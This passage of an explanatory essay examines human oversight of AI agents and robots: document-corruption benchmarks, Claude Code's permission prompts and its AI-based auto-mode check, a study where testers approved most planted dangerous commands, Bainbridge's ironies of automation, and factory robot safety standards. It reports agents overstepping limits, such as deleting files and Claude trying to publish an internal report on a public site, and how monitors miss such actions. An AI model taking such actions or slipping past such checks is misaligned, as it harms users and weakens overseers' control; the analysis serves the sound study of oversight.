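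The paper also separates deletion from corruption by counting the items in a document. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 80 per cent, the five missing entries account for 5 points of deletion, and the other 15 points are corruption, meaning entries that are present but wrong. For the weakest models, 70 to 73 per cent of the loss was deletion. For the stronger Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, deletion made up only 22 to 27 per cent, so most of their loss was corruption.

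Laban and colleagues did not test human reviewers, but they suggest that deletions may be easier to notice because the document shrinks, while corruption takes more careful reading. Word's Track Changes would mark both. A struck-out entry that nobody asked to remove looks suspicious by itself, but a reviewer has to know the right number to suspect a changed one. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which introduces another benchmark for office documents, opens with a workbook that gives California's January electricity total as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours when the records imply 20,075,477, and neither figure would look wrong to someone without those records.

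Marks also help less when an edit rearranges the document. After the ledger has been split and merged, a line-by-line comparison may show differences almost everywhere, and a wrong amount is hard to spot among hundreds of harmless moves. In tests of single round trips with GPT 5.2, tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying tended to score lower than those that only manipulated short strings of text. The correlations were weak (about −0.08), but they suggest that the edits hardest to review are also somewhat more likely to go wrong.

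Rare, severe errors are harder to find by sampling than frequent small ones. Suppose a reviewer has time to check only three pages of a 30-page report. If the model has made a small slip on every page, she will find some at once and know to read the rest. If it has ruined one page and no others, she has a one in ten chance of checking that page. Otherwise she sees three clean pages and concludes that the model is reliable. Experience can mislead her in the same way. Gemini's first round trip contained a critical error in 6.5 per cent of runs, about one in 15, so she could easily review a dozen good results before seeing a bad one.

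A crude automatic check can catch many severe errors. Shanti Greene of AnswerRocket, a company that sells AI software to businesses, told IT Brew that firms should compare word counts on documents that shouldn't change. A word count would reveal that half the ledger is missing, but not that "4.2 million" has become "4.7 million". Adding up the ledger's amounts would catch that change, but not an expense in the wrong category.

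An overall rating from a second model appears to be a weak check on edited documents. When GPT 5.4 rated how similar the returned documents were to the originals overall, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in scores among documents of similar length. The models used as judges tended to rate a damaged document highly if it looked right on the surface. A checker that compares the two versions entry by entry might do better.

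### Limits of the test

Every task in DELEGATE-52 has to be reversible, which rules out most rewriting for style. The account manager's request, "Make the summary clearer", could not have been included because it has no unique inverse. The score also covers a pair of edits, so you can't tell from it whether the ledger went wrong in the split or in the merge. Half of the 20 interactions undo the other half, which few people would ask for at work. A high score means only that the content survived, so a clumsy split that is easy to merge again would score well.

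Laban and colleagues also included no human checks between steps. The team's follow-up, Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that production systems can reduce such damage with verification loops and tools built for specific document types. That is plausible, since the experiment used basic tools, but the follow-up doesn't measure how much these additions help. Laban told IT Brew that the corruption figures "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction".

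In other respects the test was easier than office work. The documents were short and the instructions complete, whereas people often make a vague request and clarify it over several messages. According to the paper, such exchanges would probably make the losses worse. The scores could therefore overstate or understate the losses in a report after 20 real edits, probably depending on how much anyone checked along the way.

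The scores also describe models that developers have since replaced. The newest GPT model in the test dates from March 2026, and Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5. Models had improved quickly before the test. A version of GPT 4o scored 14.7, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. Newer models may well do much better, so the April figures are a poor guide to current models' scores. Even so, a high score on short tasks does not imply safe behaviour in long workflows. *WordEval* (2026), a November benchmark for edits in Word, warns of this limit in its own controlled tasks.

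Later benchmarks bear on two of the April experiment's findings, though they use different tasks and scoring and so do not replicate it. *DocOps* (2026), published in July, found that results depended heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. One open model, Qwen3.6-27B, passed 47.6 per cent of tasks with the Terminus-2 harness, substantially more than when it used document tools directly. This supports Microsoft's point that results from DELEGATE-52's basic tools are a poor guide to how better-designed systems perform. But the best combination of model and harness in *DocOps* was still far from fully reliable, and agents had particular trouble tracking a document's state over many steps.

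*WordInferBench* (November 2026) tested whether agents editing Word files left everything outside the target unchanged. Claude 4.6 Opus, one of the three best models in the April test, this time ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. It passed the check in 89.6 per cent of cases where it had to infer the edit from the document's context, so roughly one edit in ten changed something it shouldn't have. Common failures across the benchmark included altered text and formatting that spread to unrelated parts of the file.

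## Approving an agent's actions one by one: what people catch and miss

In DELEGATE-52, documents went wrong while nobody was checking them. One remedy is to make an agent wait for a person's approval before each action. The best measurements of how well this works come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads and edits the project's files and runs commands on the developer's computer. A command is a line of text that the computer carries out immediately, and it can do anything from listing the files in a folder to deleting a company's database.

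### What a permission prompt asks

Suppose a developer tells Claude Code to clean up old branches, the parallel versions of a project in which programmers try out changes. With manual approval, the agent can read files freely, but it needs his permission to change one or run a command. Before deleting any branches, it shows him the command. He can allow it, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. He is at level 5 of the ten-level ladder and in the role Feng and colleagues call approver. Nothing happens until he answers, so he doesn't have to react quickly.

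He does have to understand the command, though. A command that deletes branches on his own machine can look similar to one that deletes them on a server he shares with colleagues. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt gave too little information because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

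Approving actions also differs from reviewing the finished code, which can be correct even if the agent deleted something important while writing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied the two separately, so it is unclear whether developers who read code carefully also look closely at the actions they approve.

A developer may face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, and many find ways to avoid them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether. Avoiding the prompts is risky. In 80 of the 290 reports of file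 damage, users had let the agent act without asking.

### How the automated check works

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a second AI model approve or block actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version in which the agent could read and search files without a check. It could also edit files inside the project folder unchecked, because developers can review and reverse those edits through version control. Most other actions, including most commands and web requests, went to the second model before they could take effect.

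The model first gave a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flagged an action, it judged the action again, reasoning step by step, and this second judgement was final. It received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that the agent couldn't talk the model into approving something.

In the branch example, the check should stop the agent from deleting branches on the shared server, because the developer may have meant only his own. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

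### The planted command

Anthropic compared the check with human approval in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work in a coding environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

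The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands got past the person but not the check, and six got past the check but not the person. The remaining two counts follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
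| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that if either a person or the check could stop a command, adding the person would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. People caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5 per cent of those it missed.

Ghanem proposes a way to test whether an AI system that writes code and one that checks it tend to fail on the same cases: compare the failures they share with the number expected if they failed independently. The same arithmetic works here. If the person's misses had been unrelated to the check's, about

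$$1{,}053 \times \frac{910}{1{,}053} \times \frac{116}{1{,}053} \approx 100$$

commands would have got past both. The actual number was 110. The overlap is small, and it may simply mean that some of the commands looked less alarming than others.

People also did worse as the prompts accumulated. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the natural explanation, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted prompt at random. If it didn't, testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which would account for part of the fall. About 83 per cent of the dangerous commands got through even early in a session, so fatigue cannot be the main problem, and shorter sessions would help only a little.

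### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic designed this test of its own product, and it benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions. It reports that teams and businesses using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more "pull requests", or packages of code changes submitted for review. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A developer might look harder at a command that could erase a year of his own work, or less carefully when facing a deadline. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue or delivery pressure instead of trust. But to match the check, developers on real projects would have to catch about six and a half times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, which seems unlikely.

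Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, not to ordinary ones.

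The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which real mistakes often aren't. The early version of the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

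A person has an advantage in these cases because she knows what she meant. Testers in the August study had little chance to use this advantage because they were not working on their own projects.

It also couldn't test a concern that Ghanem raises about AI systems checking each other. Models trained on similar data may share blind spots, so a checker may be especially likely to miss errors made by its own kind of model. In the version that Anthropic described, the checker was itself a Claude model, but the dangerous commands in the August study were planted rather than proposed by Claude. The check missed 11 per cent of those commands and 17 per cent of Claude's own 52 mistakes. The gap fits Ghanem's concern but is weak evidence for it, because the 52 mistakes were probably subtler and the check was an older version.

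### The cost of blocking harmless actions

The check's score of 89 per cent on the planted commands means little on its own, because the August study does not report how many harmless actions the check also blocks. A check that blocked every action would have scored 100 per cent, and so would a tester who refused every prompt.

Anthropic tested the early version on 10,000 real actions by Claude Code at the company. The quick first judgement alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of them. Adding the slower second judgement cut this to 0.4 per cent, but the check then missed 17 per cent of the 52 real mistakes, up from 6.6 per cent.

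When dangerous actions are rare, most of the early check's blocks can be mistakes even if it blocks only 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a rate invented for the arithmetic. Among 10,000 actions, the check would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 of the harmless ones, so about five in six of its blocks would be mistakes.

Most of these mistakes would do little harm, because the agent usually finds another route. The risk grows when a person can override the block, because someone who sees mostly false warnings may learn to dismiss them. Overriding warnings can be expensive, as it was when a Citigroup trader did so in 2022.

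### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code can also write a plan and ask the user to approve it before starting work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of these plans but only 3 per cent of requests for single actions.

Rejecting only 3 per cent of the requested actions could be exactly right if the other 97 per cent were harmless, so that figure does not by itself prove carelessness. The planted commands are much better evidence, because the right answer was known. Some of the 39 per cent of plans that users rejected may have been sound, since a developer may reject a sound plan because he prefers another method or has just remembered a requirement.

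Still, the gap suggests that people engage more with plans than with single commands. A plan comes at a natural pause and concerns what the developer wants, which he knows better than the agent does, whereas a command typically interrupts other work and concerns a technical detail. If he has only a few minutes for review, he will probably use them better on the plan.

But approving a plan cannot replace checking the actions. A harmless-sounding step such as "remove old branches" may lead to a command that deletes colleagues' work. Agents also depart from plans when something goes wrong. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. No sensible plan would have included that step, so the user could not have rejected it in advance. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

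It would be better to ask the developer about the plan, have software check the individual actions, and ask him again before anything he couldn't undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether the user could recover from the action. "This will permanently delete 14 branches on the shared server" would give the developer a much better basis for refusing than the command alone.

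### From approving to monitoring

As users gain experience, they seem to choose manual approval less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of usage data, found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, it asks a question or the user stops it.

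Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. New users review each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. With experience, they move from being in the loop to being on the loop, where they let the agent work, watch it, and step in when it goes wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users supervise better. Users who have turned off the prompts can no longer use them to refuse an action, so some of their interruptions will replace refusals. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. And the most common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32 per cent of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical information or corrections, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. More interruptions of this kind might not reduce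 the number of harmful actions.

Monitoring also brings back the time limit, because the developer has to notice a deletion and stop it before it takes effect. This may be impossible when a single command does the deleting.

### Bainbridge on watching machines

Psychologists knew about the weaknesses of human monitoring long before coding agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described chemical plants and other industrial processes in which computers had taken over routine control while people watched for faults. She cited vigilance experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not stay visually attentive for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She concluded that people cannot reliably watch for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it.

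Someone also has to notice if the alarm fails, and people are unlikely to watch it closely if it has worked well for a long time. Managers sometimes tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People who click "allow" a hundred times a day seem similarly able to do so without noticing what they are approving.

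She also pointed out that paying more attention would not enable a person to check each decision as it happens, because companies install automatic control to make certain decisions faster than a person can, using more information. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable overall. For someone to check the details, the computer has to work at a speed and in a way that they can follow, even if this is less efficient.

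Taking over also takes time. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has only been monitoring may not have that feel when an alarm goes off. He may also have lost some skill through lack of practice, just when the fault calls for unusual actions. Similarly, a developer who returns to a long agent session has to work out what the agent has done before he can tell whether its next step makes sense.

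The comparison with industrial plants holds only in part. Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, short enough to watch. By January 2026, however, the longest 0.1 per cent lasted over 45 minutes, well past Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Anthropic notes that software is also unusually easy to supervise, because developers can test and compare the results before releasing them. These checks protect the code better than anything the agent deletes or sends while writing it.

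Bainbridge thought only a reliable automatic response could handle faults that develop within seconds. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

### Should a person have to approve every action?

Few people who study agents now defend approving every action as the main safeguard, but they disagree about what should replace it.

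**Graduated autonomy** has support among AI companies, government safety institutes and academic researchers. People supervise an agent closely at first and relax the approval requirements as it proves reliable, while keeping more control over risky or irreversible actions. The best argument for this approach is that it saves people's attention for the decisions that need it. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public programming interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent taking 250 actions a day would need about two approvals, few enough for a person to read properly. The estimate is rough because it relies on Claude's own classifications.

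It is hard to tell when an agent has proved reliable. If it completes 1,000 independent actions without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At 250 actions a day, that would mean a disaster roughly every 32 hours. A clean record of ordinary edits is also weak evidence of how an agent will handle its first change to a live database, and a new model may behave differently from the one that earned the record. Past approvals are an even worse measure. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that a user who keeps clicking "allow" has not shown that he wants the system to decide for him. A 97 per cent approval rate might only reflect users' fatigue, which would make it a poor reason for a company to relax its controls.

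Supporters can reply that an agent's autonomy doesn't have to increase for every action at once. A developer could let the agent run tests without asking once it has had a week of good results, but never let it delete shared files without approval. This seems right, as long as someone other than the agent decides whether an action needs approval.

**A limit on full autonomy.** Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that no record of good performance should justify giving an agent full autonomy. They rank systems by how much control the model has, from one whose output has no effect on how a program runs to one that writes and executes new code. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and execute code beyond predefined constraints. The more control a model has, the further its errors can spread. A wrong answer in a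 chat misleads one reader, but an agent may choose the wrong tool because of it and then base several more steps on the result. They argue that an agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override the controls people rely on to stop it. They favour semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

One objection is that their boundary is hard to apply. Claude Code writes and runs new code, which puts it at the top of their ranking, but it does so under permission rules, so it may not count as fully autonomous by their definition. Another objection is that formally keeping some human control does not ensure much control in practice. The testers in the August study could refuse the dangerous command, but six out of seven allowed it.

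This finding doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues, because if people are bad at catching dangerous actions, it matters more that the agent can't take certain actions at all. Anthropic's auto mode uses a version of this idea. For example, its check is meant never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. How well this pre-set limit holds depends on whether the check recognises the action and whether the agent can find a way around it.

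**Anthropic's case against compulsory approval.** In February, Anthropic argued that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. It wanted rules to focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and step in when it matters. The August results considerably strengthen the case against requiring approval. A law that required approval of every command would produce a complete record of human consent, but if developers behaved like the testers, most dangerous commands would still go through.

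They do less to support the second part, since Anthropic measured how often people interrupt but not how often they interrupt in time to prevent harm. Testers who missed a dangerous command when the software stopped and showed it to them would probably do no better at spotting it among hundreds of actions scrolling past. The results are also stronger evidence against frequent, technical prompts than against approval in general. A rule that required a person to approve only a few irreversible actions, described in plain language, would avoid much of Anthropic's objection.

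There is also a reason to keep people involved regardless of how many errors they catch. Ghanem accepts that independent software can take over much of the checking, but argues that people must still decide what the system is supposed to do, answer for the results and have the authority to stop it. Pressing "allow" on every command is a poor way to do any of these. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) also argue that agents need more than a human in the loop, because they can act quickly across many systems and turn a small mistake into a large one.

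Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems. In August it described auto mode as safer than the way a typical user handles approval prompts, but not risk-free. It had previously said that switching to the early version was arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

### Beyond software development

Automated checking is spreading to people who have never written a command. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October, it said it would do the same in most Claude apps the following week, and that its August figures apply only to Claude Code.

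Results from programming may not carry over to other office work. If the account manager asks Claude to update her clients, the check has to determine whether she wanted Claude to send each message or only draft it. The early version most often made mistakes on questions of consent like this one.

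## Robot arms that work beside people

Claude Code can wait at a permission prompt for as long as its user needs, but a robot arm's control loop runs too fast for a person to approve each step. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors for robots that work near people, describes a robot whose control loop runs 500 times a second. If each approval took three seconds, a person would need 25 minutes to approve one second of movement.

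Approving a whole movement in advance would be quicker but wouldn't help much, because the danger depends on where people are when the arm moves. A path that was clear when a worker approved it may have her hand in it two seconds later. A stop button helps with faults that develop slowly, but by the earlier calculation, an arm can cover the last 20 centimetres before anyone presses it.

Factories therefore do most of the human oversight before the robot starts. Engineers assess the risks, set limits on speed, force and reach, and install safety functions that slow or stop the arm automatically. A worker beside a running arm is not really its supervisor, and her safety shouldn't depend on her watching it.

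### Assessing the risks in advance

The main international standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), covers the robot itself. Part 2 covers the finished installation and applies mainly to the integrator, the company that combines the arm with its tool, sensors and surrounding machinery. ISO standards are voluntary, though laws such as the EU Machinery Regulation give companies reasons to follow them.

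The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had little detail on robots that share a space with people. ISO filled the gap in 2016 with a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and in 2025 moved most of that document's requirements into Part 2 of ISO 10218. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the documents clause by clause. The formula for a safe distance between person and robot is now in a normative annex, so anyone who claims to follow the standard has to use it. The force and pressure limits for 29 body regions kept their 2016 values and are in an informative (non-binding) annex, although the binding text refers to them.

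ISO (2025) still describes the specification as a complement to Part 2, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* predicts that it will eventually become a separate standard. But an integrator starting a new installation should work from the 2025 edition.

That edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because ISO holds that only an application can be collaborative. The application includes the arm, its tool, the objects it handles and the program it runs. A slow, padded arm might be safe handing a worker cardboard boxes but dangerous handing her knives.

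The risk assessment follows ISO 12100, a general method for machinery. The integrator identifies what could hurt someone, estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be, and reduces the risks that are too high. Part 2 now lists 22 kinds of task that the assessment must consider, up from ten. They range from commissioning the robot to disposing of it. The revised standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a worker reaching past a moving arm to free a jammed part.

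According to Machine Design, Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, while a sensor can trigger a protective stop automatically. Other functions hold the arm below a set speed or limit its stopping time. Another annex sets minimum reliability levels for these functions, so a program that usually slows the arm in time would not be good enough. The 2025 edition also adds cybersecurity requirements, since an intruder who can switch off a safety function can make the arm dangerous.

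Like a list of actions that need approval, these measures cover only what somebody foresaw. But an integrator has weeks to think them through and can test the result before anyone stands near the arm.

### Four ways to share a space

Hartmann and colleagues list four methods that carried over from the 2016 specification. The simplest is monitored standstill, in which the arm stops before a worker enters its space and resumes when the worker leaves. While it is stopped, its motors stay powered and a safety function checks that it doesn't move. This suits jobs where the arm and the worker take turns, such as loading parts into a fixture, but the arm does nothing useful while the worker is there.

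With hand guiding, the worker moves the arm herself by a handle or similar device. A common safeguard is a three-position switch that permits movement only in the middle position, so the arm stops if she lets go or clenches her hand in alarm. Hand guiding is the only one of the four methods that depends on a person's continuous control.

Speed and separation monitoring lets the arm keep working while people move around it, as long as it can stop before it touches them. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes installations in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed while both are clear. When a person enters the warning field, the arm slows in proportion to their remaining distance from the protective field, and it stops if they enter that field. For example,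 if the protective field ends 1.1 metres from the arm and the warning field ends at 2.1 metres, the arm runs at half speed when the person is 1.6 metres away.

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it mild. The engineer has to consider two kinds. In transient contact, the arm bumps a hand that is free to move away, and in quasi-static contact it presses the hand against something. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the resulting speed limit as

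$$v_{max} = \frac{F_{max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}}$$

where $F_{max}$ is the highest permitted force, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. To take invented numbers, suppose the limit is 100 newtons, the stiffness 40,000 newtons per metre, the arm's effective mass 5 kilograms and the hand's 1.25. The arm may then move at 0.5 metres per second. If the hand is resting against a table, it can't recoil, so it behaves in the calculation like an enormously heavy object, and the limit falls to about 0.22. The motors may also keep pushing after the impact, which is why the arm needs a limit on force as well as speed.

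Such speeds are slow for a factory. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that applications needing higher speeds will often do better with separation monitoring or an ordinary fence. They also expect the extra measuring and paperwork to raise engineering costs, which might discourage companies from setting up shared workspaces they don't need. That seems reasonable, since a fence protects people even if no sensor detects them.

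### How far away is far enough

For separation monitoring, the engineer has to calculate the shortest distance that may be left between a person and any dangerous moving part. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) reproduces the formula from ISO/TS 15066, and *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) gives the same one:

$$S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

- $S_h$ is the distance the person covers from the moment the danger arises until the robot has stopped.
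- $S_r$ is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake.
- $S_s$ is the distance it covers while braking.
- $C$ is the intrusion distance, or how far part of a body can get into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. A scanner near the floor may find a worker's legs only after her outstretched arm is well inside.
- $Z_d$ allows for error in the person's measured position.
- $Z_r$ allows for error in the robot's position.

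If the system doesn't measure how fast people are moving, the engineer assumes that they walk towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. Take an illustrative arm that moves towards the worker at 1.0 metre per second. Its safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. Let $C$, $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ add up to 0.2 metres. Then, in metres,

$$S = 1.6 \times (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09$$

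or about 1.1 metres. More than half of that is the worker's own walking, which continues while the arm brakes.

Now suppose that there is no scanner and someone has to notice the danger and press a stop button, which takes her one second instead of the system's 0.1. Nothing else changes:

$$S = 1.6 \times (1.0 + 0.3) + 1.0 \times 1.0 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 3.43$$

The distance grows to about 3.4 metres, which is too far away for anyone to work beside the arm. The person and the arm approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, so each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres. A one-second reaction time is also optimistic, because it assumes that she is watching and has the button in reach. The vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited suggest that she won't still be watching after half an hour in which nothing happens.

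Slowing the arm works much better. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* rearranges the calculation to give the highest speed allowed at a given distance. With the same braking strength and allowances as in the example, the arm can still move at about 0.23 metres per second when the worker is half a metre away.

The calculated distance is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) reached a distance of about 0.35 metres for a slow arm, partly by assuming that people in its small workspace move at no more than 0.8 metres per second. At the usual 1.6 metres per second, the same arm would need about 0.53 metres. The lower speed may be right for someone standing at a bench, but a person who trips or lunges for a falling part moves faster. Even 1.6 metres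 per second is a walking pace, so the formula doesn't fully protect someone who runs.

### When a learned model chooses the movements

Most factory arms repeat a program, so an engineer can run it, measure where the arm goes and how hard it pushes, and expect the same results the next day. Since about 2023, researchers have built vision-language-action models, general-purpose models that turn camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) gives a central place to RT-2, which represented robot actions as tokens, the units language models use for text.

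Such a model is much harder to test in advance, because the arm's movement depends on everything in view. The instruction "Put the cup on the shelf" may produce a new path whenever the cup, the shelf or a person is in a different place. An engineer can test a thousand arrangements and still miss one that occurs in use.

The models cope with new surroundings better than they did. The robot maker Figure published results for its Helix 2.5 model on 17 September 2026. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, from Market Business News, reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56 per cent of household trials in 30 homes they had not trained in. A version trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and they measure whether the task was finished, so a robot that knocked over a lamp before making the bed could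 still have passed.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) addresses this problem by adding safety measurements to two existing sets of simulated robot tasks and applying them to 24 models. It checks, for example, whether the robot disturbs nearby objects or spills what it carries. In one experiment, further training on the benchmark's safety labels raised the safety rate of a model called π0.5 from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent. That removed more than a third of the unsafe runs, but a robot that did 20 such tasks a day would still have nearly two unsafe runs daily. Many of these might involve nothing worse than a nudged plate, so this is not an injury rate, but it is still far too high for the model to serve as its own safety function.

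Two other benchmarks from June 2026 help explain why more testing may not settle the matter. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which uses 66 basic scenarios, found that changes to the scene or the camera image reduced models' safety far more than ordinary changes in wording did. A factory that moves a shelf or changes its lighting may therefore need to test its robot again, even if the instructions stay the same. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) evaluated eight models and reported a tension between generalisation and safety. If that holds outside simulation, buyers may have to give up some safety for the flexibility that makes these models attractive.

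Engineers usually keep the safety limits outside the model. The scanner and the safety controller cap the arm's speed and stop it at the same distance whatever movement the model chooses. The 1.1 metres in the example depends on speed, reaction time and braking, which an engineer can measure without predicting or explaining the model's behaviour.

An outside check also needs to be simple and fast to prevent collisions. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model to judge each action, and an agent that edits files can wait for the result. But the *Vision-Language-Action Safety* survey warns that a correct decision can become useless on a robot if checking it takes too long. In the worked example, a model that took half a second to reject an action would add 1.3 metres to the safe distance. A slow checker could still review a plan before the robot starts.

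Limits on speed and force don't prevent dangers that depend on context. GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* quotes an example from the roboticist George Pappas, in which a robot can safely pour hot water into a mug but not onto someone's hand. The arm may move the same way in both cases, so a speed limit would not prevent the burn. Pappas and his colleagues want several lines of defence, including explicit rules for the AI system itself.

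General-purpose models also make risk assessment harder. The 2025 standard treats the tool, the object and the program as part of the application, so if a robot will pick up anything on request, a single request can create an application that no one has assessed. An employer can restrict the robot to assessed tasks, but this gives up much of the benefit of a general-purpose model. BMW took this cautious approach in its ten-month pilot in 2025. A Figure humanoid spent about 1,250 hours moving sheet-metal parts into position for welding, and BMW put up additional barriers and partitions.

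### Why cutting the power can make a walking robot fall

When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes normally hold it in place, but a two-legged robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. *Beyond the Collision*, a vendor-written article in Machine Design, points out that an emergency stop that immediately cuts power leaves the robot unable to catch itself or lower itself under control. The fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

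Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, give the average humanoid as 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms, and warn that one could trap a toddler or an elderly person underneath it. If the robot's centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 520 joules, as much energy as the robot has when moving at 4 metres per second. The separation formula doesn't allow for falls either, so a humanoid that has stopped the required 1.1 metres from a worker can still topple over and hit her.

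It would be safer for the robot to slow down, reach a stable posture such as kneeling, and only then switch off. But that requires working motors, sensors and balance software, and a failure in one of these may be the reason for the stop. The right response may also vary with the emergency. If the robot's hand is crushing someone's fingers, the hand needs to release at once while the legs keep balancing. A single switch that cuts all power can't do both.

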